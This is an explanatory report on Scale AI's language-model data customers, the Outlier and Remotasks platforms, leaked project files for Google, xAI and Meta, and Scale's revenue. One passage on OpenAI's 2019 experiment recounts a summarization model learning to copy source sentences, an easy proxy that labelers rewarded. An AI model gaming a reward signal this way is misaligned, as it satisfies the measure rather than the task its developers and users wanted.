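# Scale AI's major customers and the AI labs behind Outlier's work

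## How AI labs buy data through Scale AI, and which customers are publicly acknowledged

Scale AI is a San Francisco company, founded in 2016, that sells human-made data that other companies use to train and test artificial intelligence. It began with self-driving car companies, which needed people to mark pedestrians and road signs in camera images. Most of its business later moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its best-known customers for language model data are frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

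Freelance contractors do much of the work on two platforms that Scale owns. On Outlier, they write, rate and correct text for language models. Remotasks is older and mainly handles images and self-driving data. Fast Company Middle East's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training*, from late 2024, describes Remotasks as the smaller of the two by then, with most of its freelancers outside the United States. Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, told the magazine that Outlier had paid hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of thousands of people in roughly a year. Pay also differs between the platforms. Goldman (2024), in *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*, found Outlier-type jobs advertised at about $30 to $60 an hour for lawyers, poets, people with doctorates and speakers of particular languages.

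Contractors often cannot tell whose model they are training, because Scale reportedly hides its big customers behind codenames. Outsiders have had to identify the customers from public statements, leaked documents, reported finances and contractors' accounts. Public statements are the most reliable of these sources, but there are surprisingly few.

### What a lab buys

Labs mostly order three kinds of data. Demonstrations are answers that people write to show a model how it should respond. Preference ratings record which of several answers to the same prompt a person liked best. Evaluation data is used to measure a model rather than train it, and consists of test questions that people write or grades they give the model's answers.

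Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used all three to make InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations, with about 13,000 prompts in that dataset. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked answers, between four and nine at a time. Ranking is an efficient thing to buy, since one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. For each pair, training reduces

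$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The quantity is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above its rival. OpenAI then adjusted the language model to earn high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: people judge a sample, and the reward model stands in for them the rest of the time.

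To evaluate the result, contractors graded answers from 1 to 7 and marked specific faults, such as invented facts or missed instructions. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That largely explains why labs pay for this material. The whole job took about 40 contractors.

Labs later ordered work that required more expertise. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, described to Goldman a process in which a model drafts something like a research paper and people then improve it. Scale also tests new versions of a lab's model while the lab is still training it. Vijay Karunamurthy, a Scale technology executive, told Fast Company Middle East that when a model's answers on a topic change, Scale questions the model further to see whether the change is lasting or shallow.

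### The path of an order

A lab orders data to improve something its model does badly. That might be answering in Farsi or answering questions about nuclear physics, two of the fields for which Outlier was recruiting in 2024. Scale turns the request into a project, a single batch of work for one customer with its own instructions and usually a codename. Outlier assigns contractors with the right background, reviewers check their work, and Scale delivers the accepted items to the lab.

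The Scale AI order that outsiders can follow most closely predates Outlier. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes it from the customer's side. OpenAI wanted its GPT-2 model to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vivid style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. There was no automatic way to measure whether it had succeeded, so the researchers needed people to judge the results.

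They sent Scale short instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The instructions for the cheerful style told labelers to "choose the most positive and happy continuation" and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected a large set of items on which several of them agreed. Freelancers received these items as hidden test questions mixed in with new items, and at the start of training they could not tell the two apart. Scale's software tracked each freelancer's estimated reliability and filtered out those who did poorly on the tests.

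OpenAI's software sent Scale a prompt and four candidate texts, and Scale returned only a number from 0 to 3, the position of the text the freelancer had picked.

On the cheerful-style task, two OpenAI researchers picked the same text 62% of the time and two Scale labelers did so 38% of the time, against 25% for random choice. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for agreement between a researcher and a labeler. The main text gives 38% for style and 46% for Reddit summaries. The appendix gives 44% and 38%, and lists the main text's figures as agreement between two labelers. The appendix figures seem more reliable because they cover every pairing and include margins of error. Under either set, the labels were informative but noisier than the researchers' own.

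For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough for labelers to prefer the retrained model to the original 86% of the time. The summaries went less well. After 60,000 labels, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to judge accuracy, and OpenAI did not catch this in time. It had asked for labels almost instantly, while the model was still learning, so by the time Scale detected a poor worker, some of that person's answers might already have gone into the training. The researchers planned to order labels in batches from then on, and suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary or correct it, instead of only picking a favorite. The later industry feature *Feeding the machine* similarly calls preference data a crude signal.

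The number of labels in a paper understates the labor behind them. Freelancers also answered test questions that OpenAI never used, and Scale threw away the work of those who did poorly. Customers do not see any of this, according to Ziegler and colleagues.

A customer can also do much of the preparation itself. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a paper from Nvidia, which makes chips and also trains language models, describes how the company's researchers chose prompts for their data vendor. They removed prompts containing code because the annotators lacked coding expertise. They sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and had a model grade each prompt's complexity on a five-point scale. They then sampled evenly across the topics and sent the prompts to the vendor in several batches.

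Contact between labs and workers has varied just as much. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened the contractors for sensitivity to harmful content, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contractors on codenamed Outlier projects have much less contact with the customer.

### What OpenAI has acknowledged

The two OpenAI papers show that Scale supplied people for OpenAI's early RLHF work. The 2019 paper names Scale as the source of its labels. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired their team of 40 people "on Upwork and through ScaleAI". Upwork is a general marketplace for freelancers, and they do not say how many people came from each, so the 40 cannot all be attributed to Scale.

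Scale gives a consistent account in its 2024 funding announcement, *Scale's Series F*, which dates its work with OpenAI from the first RLHF experiments on GPT-2 through InstructGPT "and beyond". The 2019 paper rules out the later start date in Fast Company Middle East, which reported in late 2024 that the RLHF work had begun about three years earlier, or around 2021.

The other acknowledgement people often cite is OpenAI's August 2023 announcement that it was working with Scale as "a preferred partner" for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, meaning further training of a finished model on a company's own data. OpenAI was the supplier in this arrangement, and the buyers were businesses such as the financial company Brex, which Scale helped to adapt the model. In its own post, Scale called itself "their preferred enterprise fine-tuning partner", which sounds more exclusive than OpenAI's wording. The announcement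 is good evidence that the two companies were close in 2023, but it doesn't show how much training data OpenAI was buying.

### The customer lists

Investing in Scale AI does not by itself show that a company buys data from it. When Scale raised $1 billion in May 2024 at a valuation of $13.8 billion, Amazon and Meta joined as new investors, and Nvidia, already a shareholder, invested again. In the same announcement, Scale named Meta, but not Amazon, as an organization it served.

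Other customer lists come from press coverage and company profiles. Y Combinator's *Scale AI* is an undated profile from the startup accelerator that backed Scale. CyberDB's *Scale AI*, also undated, is a company directory entry that reproduces Scale's description of itself. The most recent list is in Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a news brief about Scale's next finance chief.

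| Date | Source | AI developers and large technology companies | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2024 | Scale AI | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft | none named |
| Late 2024 | Fast Company Middle East | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Character.ai | unnamed businesses and government agencies |
| Undated | Y Combinator | Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | US Army, Defense Innovation Unit, General Motors, Toyota Research Institute, Brex, Instacart, Flexport |
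| Undated | CyberDB | Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Cohere | Fox, Accenture and others |
| December 1, 2026 | Sina Finance | Meta | EY, Mayo Clinic, US Department of Defense |

A name on such a list shows that a relationship existed at some point, but not how large it was or what the customer bought. The relationship could have been a single pilot or a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Microsoft could be listed because it bought training data, or because of the kind of joint work that Scale announced in November 2024, helping businesses build on Microsoft's Azure AI systems. None of the lists links a customer to Outlier, so they cannot show whose projects Outlier's contractors were working on.

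Lists are also slow to show that a customer has left. The late-2024 list includes OpenAI, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune in June 2025 that OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to 12 months that Scale was not the best fit (*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). That period overlaps with the list. Press reports also continue to name old customers. In December 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still named OpenAI and Google as labs that Scale's frontier data team helped, whereas the Scale spokesperson it quoted referred only to "AI lab and enterprise customers".

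Nvidia's acknowledgement is the most useful after OpenAI's. On the page for *HelpSteer 3*, a dataset for making models more helpful, Nvidia credits a partnership with Scale AI and the company Translated. Nvidia released the dataset openly, so anyone can inspect what the partnership produced. Customers rarely release such data, although OpenAI published some of its 2019 labels. Character.ai, a chatbot company, appears only in the late-2024 list.

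Anthropic and Cohere are harder to confirm as customers. Goldman wrote in May 2024 that Scale's expert workers helped train and test models for companies "from OpenAI and Cohere to Anthropic and Google", but quoted none of the four. Scale's undated description of itself on CyberDB offers some support for Cohere, listing it among the generative-AI companies that trust Scale, but Cohere does not appear to have confirmed this.

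Anthropic is best described as a reported customer without public confirmation. Neither Anthropic nor Scale appears to have confirmed that Anthropic bought training data from Scale, and Anthropic is missing from every list in the table. The two companies are connected through people who worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the 2019 paper while at OpenAI, and Goldman mentions that Scale worked on GPT-2 with the team that went on to start Anthropic. This may be why Anthropic has been named as a customer, though that is a guess.

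### Chinese labs

Scale has been clearer about which customers it refuses. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, published on Scale's website on December 5, 2026, Fenkell (2026) wrote that the company has a "long-standing policy" of not training models for Chinese labs or selling them data, and that it has turned down revenue as a result. He did not say how much revenue, or from whom.

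The statement came while the whole industry was under political pressure. In September, Dagher (2026) had argued in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that US firms were selling training data to Chinese labs and that existing law could stop them. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House select committee on China, which found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. Fenkell welcomed the committees' call for Congress to examine such sales and urged other suppliers to adopt Scale's position.

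He also wrote that Scale had taken this position from its "earliest days". However, Jeans and Cai reported in a February 2024 Forbes investigation that Wang had pursued a deal in the fall of 2022 with TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The first pilot was worth less than $1 million, and Wang hoped for a much larger contract. Members of Scale's leadership were alarmed as Wang pushed the deal through. The pilot does not contradict the policy as Fenkell worded it, because Scale was to provide insights for TikTok's advertisers rather than sell training data to a lab. It does suggest that in 2022 Scale's chief executive was still willing to take on a Chinese-owned customer for other kinds of work.

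## What leaked documents show about the work for Google, xAI and Meta

Google and xAI are not on any of the customer lists above, and the lists that include Meta don't show what it bought. Most of what outsiders know about the three companies' orders comes from documents that Scale left publicly accessible online.

### The open Google Docs

In June 2025, the month Meta bought 49% of Scale, Business Insider reported that Scale was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters had gone through thousands of pages in 85 documents. They found instructions for contractors, training data and other project material, some of it marked confidential and some open for anyone to edit (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*).

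Other files were about the contractors. Spreadsheets listed personal Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". The files also recorded pay disputes and named people Scale had banned by mistake.

Scale said it was investigating and had stopped anyone from publicly sharing documents from its systems. There was no sign that outsiders had used the files to break into anything. Scale does not seem to have called the files fakes, and when it later disputed stories about its work for Google, it mostly disputed what the documents meant. The files were also written for the people doing the work, so they are better evidence of what a project involved than any customer list. But reporters could read only the files Scale had left public, which are not a fair sample of its business.

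The codenames did not always hide the customer. Some files for codenamed projects still carried Google's branding, and contractors told Business Insider that they could often work out the customer, sometimes just by asking the chatbot who had made it. The chatbot's answer is the weakest evidence, because chatbots can be wrong about their own origins, especially if their training data includes another chatbot's answers. A logo in an instruction manual is much stronger evidence. Business Insider also saw the strongest kind, an internal list dated April 2025 that puts customers' names next to projects.

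### Google and Project Bulba

Bulba was Scale's codename for work on Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023 and renamed Gemini in 2024. At least seven of the open files were confidential manuals for Google. According to Ticong, the manuals described weaknesses in Bard, such as its trouble with complex questions, and included instructions for contractors on how to deal with them.

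In 2023, Scale's contractors had to rewrite Bard's answers to beat ChatGPT's, and they compared the two on the same prompts. One spreadsheet from October held 1,729 of these comparisons. Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework*, which summarizes Business Insider's report, says that Scale's managers thought ChatGPT's answers were better formatted and had more interesting facts. Scale offered contractors a 15% bonus for responses that beat ChatGPT's, but forbade them to copy its text.

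This was awkward for Scale because OpenAI was a customer too. Two months before the spreadsheet's date, OpenAI had announced Scale as a preferred partner for fine-tuning. OpenAI's terms of use also banned customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

Scale responded that it had never used "ChatGPT responses to train Gemini or any models". It called the comparisons "standard side-by-side evaluations", which it said people often mistake for training. Google also denied using ChatGPT's answers to train its model. Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, replied that evaluation can still shape a model.

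It helps to separate the ways in which a comparison with ChatGPT could affect Bard:

- Google could use the results only as a score, to see how often Bard wins.
- Google could look at where Bard loses and order new data to fix it. If Bard loses on formatting, for instance, contractors write well-formatted answers and Google trains on those. None of ChatGPT's text goes into Bard, but ChatGPT has decided what Bard learns. This is the sort of influence that Guzdial's point covers.
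- Contractors could rewrite a Bard answer until it beats ChatGPT's, and Google could train on the rewritten answer. The words are the contractor's, though the contractor wrote them with ChatGPT's answer in view.
- Google could train directly on ChatGPT's answers. This is what Scale and Google denied.

The spreadsheet's size doesn't show whether the comparisons were used to evaluate Bard or to train it. If the prompts were a random sample, 1,729 comparisons would measure Bard's win rate to within about 2.4 percentage points, which is precise enough for an evaluation. They would be a small training set compared with the roughly 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's demonstration data, but the spreadsheet may have been one of many.

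The bonus for beating ChatGPT is more telling, because paying graders extra when one side won would bias a comparison of the two chatbots. The bonus makes sense if the contractors were writing the winning answers, which Google could then use as demonstrations. So at least part of Bulba seems to have produced training data meant to beat ChatGPT. That is consistent with a literal reading of Scale's denial, which is about ChatGPT's own responses. It is less clear whether it is consistent with OpenAI's terms, because "develop" covers more than "train". The reporting on the files does not establish that Google deliberately trained on ChatGPT's text.

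Some of that text may have reached the project by accident. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore recounts a separate investigation by the business magazine Inc., which had obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Google program that was supposed to employ people with expertise in the relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the program filled up with what Scale's staff called spam: gibberish, wrong information and "GPT-generated thought processes". (Landymore calls this period 11 months, though the dates are more than a year apart.) Contractors were pasting in machine-written text regardless of the rules on copying.

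A former contractor told Inc. that many people on the program lacked the advanced degrees the work often required. A former Remotasks manager who had reviewed submissions said that nobody verified degrees, and that Scale's allocation team had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some whom Scale caught came back by hiding their location. To counter the spam, Scale told staff in memos to refuse or remove contractors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect machine-written text. Such tools were unreliable in 2023, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector that July because it was too inaccurate.

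Scale said that the Inc. story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers". Inc.'s documents and witnesses are good evidence of what contractors submitted, but much weaker evidence of what Google received, which would depend on how well Scale's filters worked.

Landymore's article is also the best evidence of where the Bulba contractors worked. It says the spammers came through "platforms like Remotasks and Outlier", whereas Windows Central says only that the work was done at Scale. The evidence for Remotasks is a little stronger than for Outlier, because the manager who spoke to Inc. worked at Remotasks, Outlier only launched in 2023, and Inc. had reported in 2024 on a Remotasks project called Bulba Ice. Some of Bulba was probably Outlier work, but it would be wrong to treat all of it that way.

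### xAI and Project Xylophone

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Project Xylophone was meant to make its voice assistant sound more natural in conversation. People speaking freely interrupt themselves, hesitate and change direction, and a model that has learned mainly from scripted speech won't pick up much of this. So Scale had contractors record themselves talking.

The project files included a list of conversation starters, 700 according to Ticong and 766 according to a later account. They covered a wide range of topics, and Business Insider's examples included surviving a zombie apocalypse, living on Mars and dealing with plumbing problems. Contractors recorded some conversations in groups. In another part of the project, called Grasslands, they worked alone and recorded unscripted speech in their native language.

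Two contractors told Business Insider that Grasslands paid $3 a task at first and $1 about a month later. Outlier-type jobs advertised $30 to $60 an hour in 2024, but these contractors were paid per recording, so the rates aren't directly comparable. At $1 each, a contractor would need to finish a recording every two minutes, including any preparation and retakes, to earn $30 an hour.

Ticong places Xylophone at Scale but doesn't name a platform. The evidence for Outlier is its recruitment for voice work. Outlier advertised on Built In London, without naming the customer, for people to make solo recordings and to record "natural, unscripted conversations" with other contributors. These tasks are very close to the two halves of Xylophone. Another Outlier recruitment page, *Bring your voice to AI training*, instead describes short clips in various emotional styles and a scripted call in which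 the contractor plays the host. Scale clearly used Outlier to find voices, and Outlier is the likeliest platform for Xylophone. But Scale was also collecting speech for Meta, so an advertisement for voice work could have been for Meta, Xylophone's customer or someone else.

### Meta

Meta's open files included audio clips that Scale had labeled as good or bad examples of chatbot speech, along with documents setting standards for expressiveness. A written rule such as "sound warm" leaves a lot to interpretation, so contractors are more likely to agree with each other if they have heard a clip that passes and one that fails. The Scale labelers in OpenAI's 2019 experiment also learned from example comparisons.

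Other Meta projects dealt with both how a chatbot talks and how it sounds. According to accounts from May 2025, contractors on one project made recordings in playful or emotional tones and asked the model to speak like a wizard or an excited student. Sex, politics, violence and impersonations of real people were off limits. Contractors said they often could not tell where the boundaries were because some prompts encouraged conversations that felt unusually personal.

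Ticong attributes the audio files to Scale in general. The link between Meta and Outlier comes from four contractors who told Business Insider in August 2025 that they had reviewed real conversations between users and Meta's AI. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, Smith (2025) reports that Meta had hired them through Outlier and Alignerr, a competing platform, but does not say how many came through each.

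The contractors said they regularly saw names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some users talked to the chatbot as if to a friend or romantic partner, and sent it selfies or explicit photos. Shibu (2025), in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, reports that one contractor, who reviewed thousands of chats a week, found personal information in more than half of them. Two contractors had seen selfies from users in the United States and India. Users had typed some of the personal information themselves, but Meta had also supplied personal details alongside the chat histories.

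That last detail suggests that some of the exposure was part of the job, and Meta's reply supports this. A spokesperson said Meta limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle it, but added that they may see certain personal information on projects about "AI personalization". A contractor can hardly judge whether a chatbot has tailored its answer to a user without knowing something about that user. Two of the four had also worked for other customers and said Meta's tasks were more likely to contain personal data, though two accounts are too few to establish this.

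These interviews are stronger evidence of Meta's link to Outlier than the leaked files are of Google's or xAI's. The contractors named both the customer and the platform, and Meta responded by explaining its rules for contractors. Outlier also claims on its website that its contributors "train AI for OpenAI, Meta, and Microsoft". Unlike the customer lists, this claim connects named companies to the platform, but it is undated advertising copy that doesn't mention any project, Google or xAI.

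By August 2025 Meta owned nearly half of Scale, but it was still getting some of this work done through Alignerr, a competitor.

### Counting projects

The internal list from April 2025 gives the widest view of Scale's customers. It covered more than 100 AI training projects, including at least 21 for Meta and at least 10 for xAI. Google and Apple were also on it, though Apple does not appear on any of the public lists. Without a count for Google, the list can't be used to rank the customers, and the counts for Meta and xAI are minimums.

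Even a complete count would be a poor measure of how much work each customer bought. Scale can split one order into several projects by language or type of task, or keep a very large order as one project. Ten thousand Grasslands recordings at $1 each would have cost $10,000 in contractor pay, while ten thousand items that each took a specialist an hour would have cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the 2024 rates of $30 to $60 an hour. Either order could appear on the list as a single project. The amount Scale charged the customer is also unknown, since contractor pay is only part of the price.

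The list also covers only one month, and projects can be short. Eastern Eye reports that some workers described tasks disappearing without notice. Meta's 21 projects in April might therefore reflect a steady flow of work or an unusually busy spring. The list does show that Meta was already buying a wide range of work from Scale two months before it bought its stake. The count is more informative for xAI, because it shows that Xylophone was one of at least ten projects rather than a one-off trial.

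## What financial reporting shows about Scale's growth and its largest customers

A few reported sums show how much individual customers paid, which project counts don't. Scale is private and publishes no accounts, so its financial figures come from on-the-record statements by its executives and spokespeople, documents shown to investors and seen by reporters, and unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Several websites also publish their own estimates, which are the least reliable.

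### From self-driving cars to chatbots

Before it sold to AI labs, Scale relied heavily on self-driving companies. Goldman names Cruise and Waymo as early customers. In its profile *Scale AI*, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, credits Cruise, Lyft and Voyage with taking Scale past $100 million in revenue by 2020. The technology news site The Information reports that Scale also had customers in other fields, such as the delivery company DoorDash.

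The self-driving work declined from mid-2022, as research budgets and venture funding shrank. In January 2023 Scale laid off 20% of its staff, which Contrary Research's *Scale AI* (2025) attributes to excessive hiring over the previous two years. Demand from chatbot developers then more than replaced the lost work, and by May 2024 generative AI made up 90% of Scale's business, Goldman reported.

The new work also sold for much higher prices. Sacra lists Scale's pay-as-you-go prices for image data as 2 cents per image and 6 cents per annotation. By June 2025, a single expert annotation could cost as much as $100, according to *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters story republished by Ada Derana. That maximum is about 1,700 times the listed price of an image annotation.

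### Revenue in 2023 and 2024

The best-supported figure for Scale's 2024 revenue is about $870 million. The Information found it in documents shown to investors, and unnamed sources gave the same number to Bloomberg and Reuters. All three reports could be based on the same documents, so they may not be independent.

There is no direct figure for Scale's 2023 revenue, but company spokesperson Joe Osborne said in April 2025 that revenue had grown 160% in 2024. Since 2024 revenue was $870 million, 2023 revenue was about $335 million (870 / 2.6). *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the venture capital firm Bond, gives the same estimate.

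People familiar with the figures also told The Information that Scale's sales nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2024, to almost $400 million. That implies sales of roughly $100 million in the first half of 2023. Subtracting these amounts from the full-year totals gives sales for the second half of each year.

| Period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | more than $100 million | estimate by Sacra |
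| First half of 2023 | about $100 million | calculated from the reported near-quadrupling |
| Second half of 2023 | about $235 million | calculated by subtraction |
| All of 2023 | about $335 million | calculated from the company's growth rate |
| First half of 2024 | almost $400 million | unnamed people, The Information |
| Second half of 2024 | about $470 million | calculated by subtraction |
| All of 2024 | about $870 million | investor documents, The Information |

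Scale was still growing at the end of 2024, but much more slowly than its annual growth rate of 160%. Based on rough half-year figures, revenue in the first half of 2024 was about 70% higher than in the previous six months, and revenue in the second half was only about 18% higher than in the first.

### Why some sites give $760 million for 2023

Some investor sites put Scale's 2023 revenue at more than twice the figure in the table. Sacra gives $760 million, which it calls "ARR" (annual recurring revenue) in one place and "revenue" in another. For a subscription company, ARR is the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Labs buy data in batches, so Scale's ARR is closer to a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue projected over a full year.

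Full-year 2023 revenue of $760 million doesn't fit the other evidence. It would mean that revenue grew only 14% in 2024, but the company put growth at 160%. Scale would also have had to earn about $660 million in the second half of 2023 and then only $400 million in the first half of 2024.

The $760 million figure is plausible as a run rate at the end of 2023. It works out to $63 million a month, and Scale averaged about $67 million a month in the first half of 2024. Contrary Research also treats the figure as a run rate and calls it an "unverified estimate". Sacra divides Scale's 2024 valuation of $13.8 billion by $760 million to get a multiple of 18 times revenue, but using $335 million gives 41 times.

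Other databases err in the opposite direction. Techleap's *Scale*, an entry in a Dutch startup database, estimates 2023 revenue at $144 million, which is almost certainly too low because Scale seems to have earned about $100 million in the first half of that year alone.

### The $1.5 billion run rate and the $2 billion forecast

Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025) cites one unnamed person as saying that Scale had a run rate of $1.5 billion at the end of 2024 and expected revenue of $2 billion in 2025.

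The $1.5 billion run rate is hard to reconcile with the revenue. If it was based on the last quarter of 2024, Scale earned $375 million in that quarter and only about $95 million in the one before, less than half its quarterly average earlier in the year. If it was based on December alone, Scale earned $125 million that month, after averaging about $69 million in the previous five. Several large projects starting at once could explain such a jump. Or the $1.5 billion may measure contracts signed rather than work delivered. Osborne said that Scale had "secured more than $1.5 billion in new business" in 2024. The two figures are close enough that they may be the same, though nobody has reported that they are.

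Run rates are particularly unreliable for a business like Scale's. If a lab orders $30 million of data for delivery evenly over November, December and January, the order adds $10 million to December's revenue and therefore $120 million to the run rate based on that month. Scale will receive only $30 million from the order. According to Sacra, Scale's enterprise customers make annual volume commitments, which should make revenue somewhat steadier. Even so, two of Reuters's sources said that the structure of data-labeling contracts would let Google move its work elsewhere quickly.

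To meet its $2 billion forecast for 2025, Scale had to grow revenue by 130% in a year. That was ambitious given the slowdown in late 2024, though less so if Scale did begin 2025 at $125 million a month. Faisal reports that Scale's goal for 2026 is more than $1 billion, about half of what it had expected for 2025.

### Missed targets and the cost of growth

Early in 2024, Scale told prospective investors it expected to pass $1 billion in revenue that year. It ended the year about 15% short, according to documents The Information saw, so the target must have been about $1.02 billion. In May 2024, Wang told Goldman that revenue was growing 200% year on year. Growth of 200% from $335 million would bring revenue to almost exactly the same total, so Wang was probably describing the target that Scale later missed.

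Wang also expected annual recurring revenue to reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024. If the reported run rate of $1.5 billion is the same measure, Scale beat that goal even though it missed its revenue target.

Scale also missed its profit target. Wang had expected the company to be profitable by the end of 2024, though Scale would not tell Goldman whether that meant profit under standard accounting rules or a measure that excluded some expenses. Durán's *Meta to take US$15b Scale stake, CEO to lead 'superintelligence' lab*, citing The Information, reports that Scale instead lost about $150 million before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. The loss didn't threaten the company's survival, because Scale held more than $900 million in cash at the time of the Meta deal, a figure that comes from a report carried by Kalkine Media.

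Scale has not published its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, which at Scale are largely contractors' pay. Sacra estimates it at 50% or more, and Contrary Research at 50% to 60%. Weinberg's *The Fuzzy Math Behind Scale AI's Valuation* puts the May 2024 valuation of $13.8 billion at more than 25 times that year's expected gross profit. This provides a partial check on the estimates, since it implies an expected gross profit below about $550 million, or at most 54% of the revenue target. Databricks, a software company, expected a margin of 78% that year. Software costs little to sell again, whereas Scale has to pay people for each new batch of data.

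At a 50% margin, Scale would have had about $435 million left in 2024 after direct costs. A $150 million loss would then mean it spent about $585 million on everything else, including its own employees, sales and research.

### Google's share

Google was Scale's largest customer, according to Reuters's sources, and is the only AI lab whose annual spending with Scale has been reported. The sources said it spent about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue. One said Google had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025.

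The $200 million would be 10% of Scale's revenue that year if the company met its very ambitious $2 billion forecast, or 23% if revenue stayed at its 2024 level. The forecast implies that Scale expected most of its growth to come from other customers. Google's spending was due to rise by a third, while revenue from everyone else would have had to rise from $720 million to $1.8 billion. None of the reports explains which customers were expected to spend the extra billion dollars.

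Scale's largest customer accounted for 17% of its revenue in 2024. The combined share of its three largest customers can only be estimated as a range. If no other customer spent more than Google, the top three paid at most $450 million, or 52% of revenue, and the true share could be much lower.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of customers. If 90% of Scale's 2024 revenue came from generative AI, that was about $780 million. Five customers spending $150 million each would account for only $750 million, so there must have been at least six. There were probably more, because Reuters's sources said OpenAI spent far less than Google. Scale had either several other large buyers or many smaller ones. The 90% could include businesses building their own chatbots as well as AI labs.

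Depending on a few customers is riskier when they have the same reason to leave. Reuters described Scale's core business as resting on a few customers, and most of its revenue came from companies that build AI models. If Google left because it no longer trusted Scale with its plans, Google's competitors might well leave too. A supplier that also got 17% of its revenue from Google, but the rest from hospitals, carmakers and government agencies, would be less exposed to that risk.

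### The other labs

The only evidence of how much OpenAI paid Scale is that it was "far less" than Google's $150 million, which could mean $75 million or $10 million. There are no reported annual figures for Microsoft, xAI or Meta.

The Information reported in June 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had paid "startups like Scale billions of dollars in recent years". That total covers the whole industry over several years, so it can't be used to estimate any one lab's spending with Scale or to show that Anthropic was a customer. The same article names Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as Scale customers but gives no amounts.

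Meta's spending is especially hard to estimate because its purchase of data became part of its investment. Citing two people familiar with the deal, Albergotti (2025) reports in *Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* that a large part of the money obliged Scale to do future work for Meta. Albergotti describes the investment as partly an advance payment for data, but doesn't say how much of it was. Even a tenth of the money would be more than Scale's entire 2024 revenue. The report is good evidence that Meta expected to keep buying data, but it doesn't show how much Meta had been paying before the deal.

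### How much of the revenue was Outlier's

No published figure separates Outlier's revenue from the rest of Scale's, which includes revenue from self-driving car data and from work for businesses and government. The government work includes a $249 million contract with the US Department of Defense, according to Sacra. Contracts of that size usually run for several years, so the full amount shouldn't be subtracted from any one year's revenue.

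Contractors' pay gives a better idea of Outlier's size. Its general manager said it had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars in the year or so to late 2024, which, taken literally, means at least $200 million. With a gross margin of 50% to 60%, Scale's direct costs for all its work in 2024 would have been about $350 million to $435 million, so pay to Outlier's contractors probably made up around half of those costs or more. The periods don't match exactly and the margin is an estimate, but Outlier is unlikely to have been a small part of the business.

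The same isn't possible for Google's $150 million, because some of that work may have gone through Remotasks. At a 50% margin, about $75 million of it would have covered contractors' pay and other direct costs across both platforms. If Google left, contractors would lose most of that $75 million, and Scale would lose the other $75 million in gross profit, equal to half its 2024 loss.

### Surge AI

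Scale was the best-known company in its field but apparently not the largest. Surge AI, a competitor that also sells human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Vinn and Hu (2025), who name Google and OpenAI among its customers. Sacra's *Surge AI raises capital after profitability* estimates the total at $1.2 billion, which would be 38% more than the $870 million in Scale's investor documents. Surge is also private, and Sacra's estimate is weaker evidence than those documents, but even $1 billion would put Surge ahead of Scale.

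The two companies shared customers, so a lab's spending with Scale can be a poor measure of how much human data it buys. Reuters's sources said Google had been trying to spread its work among more suppliers for over a year before the Meta deal. Scale may therefore have depended more on Google than the reverse.

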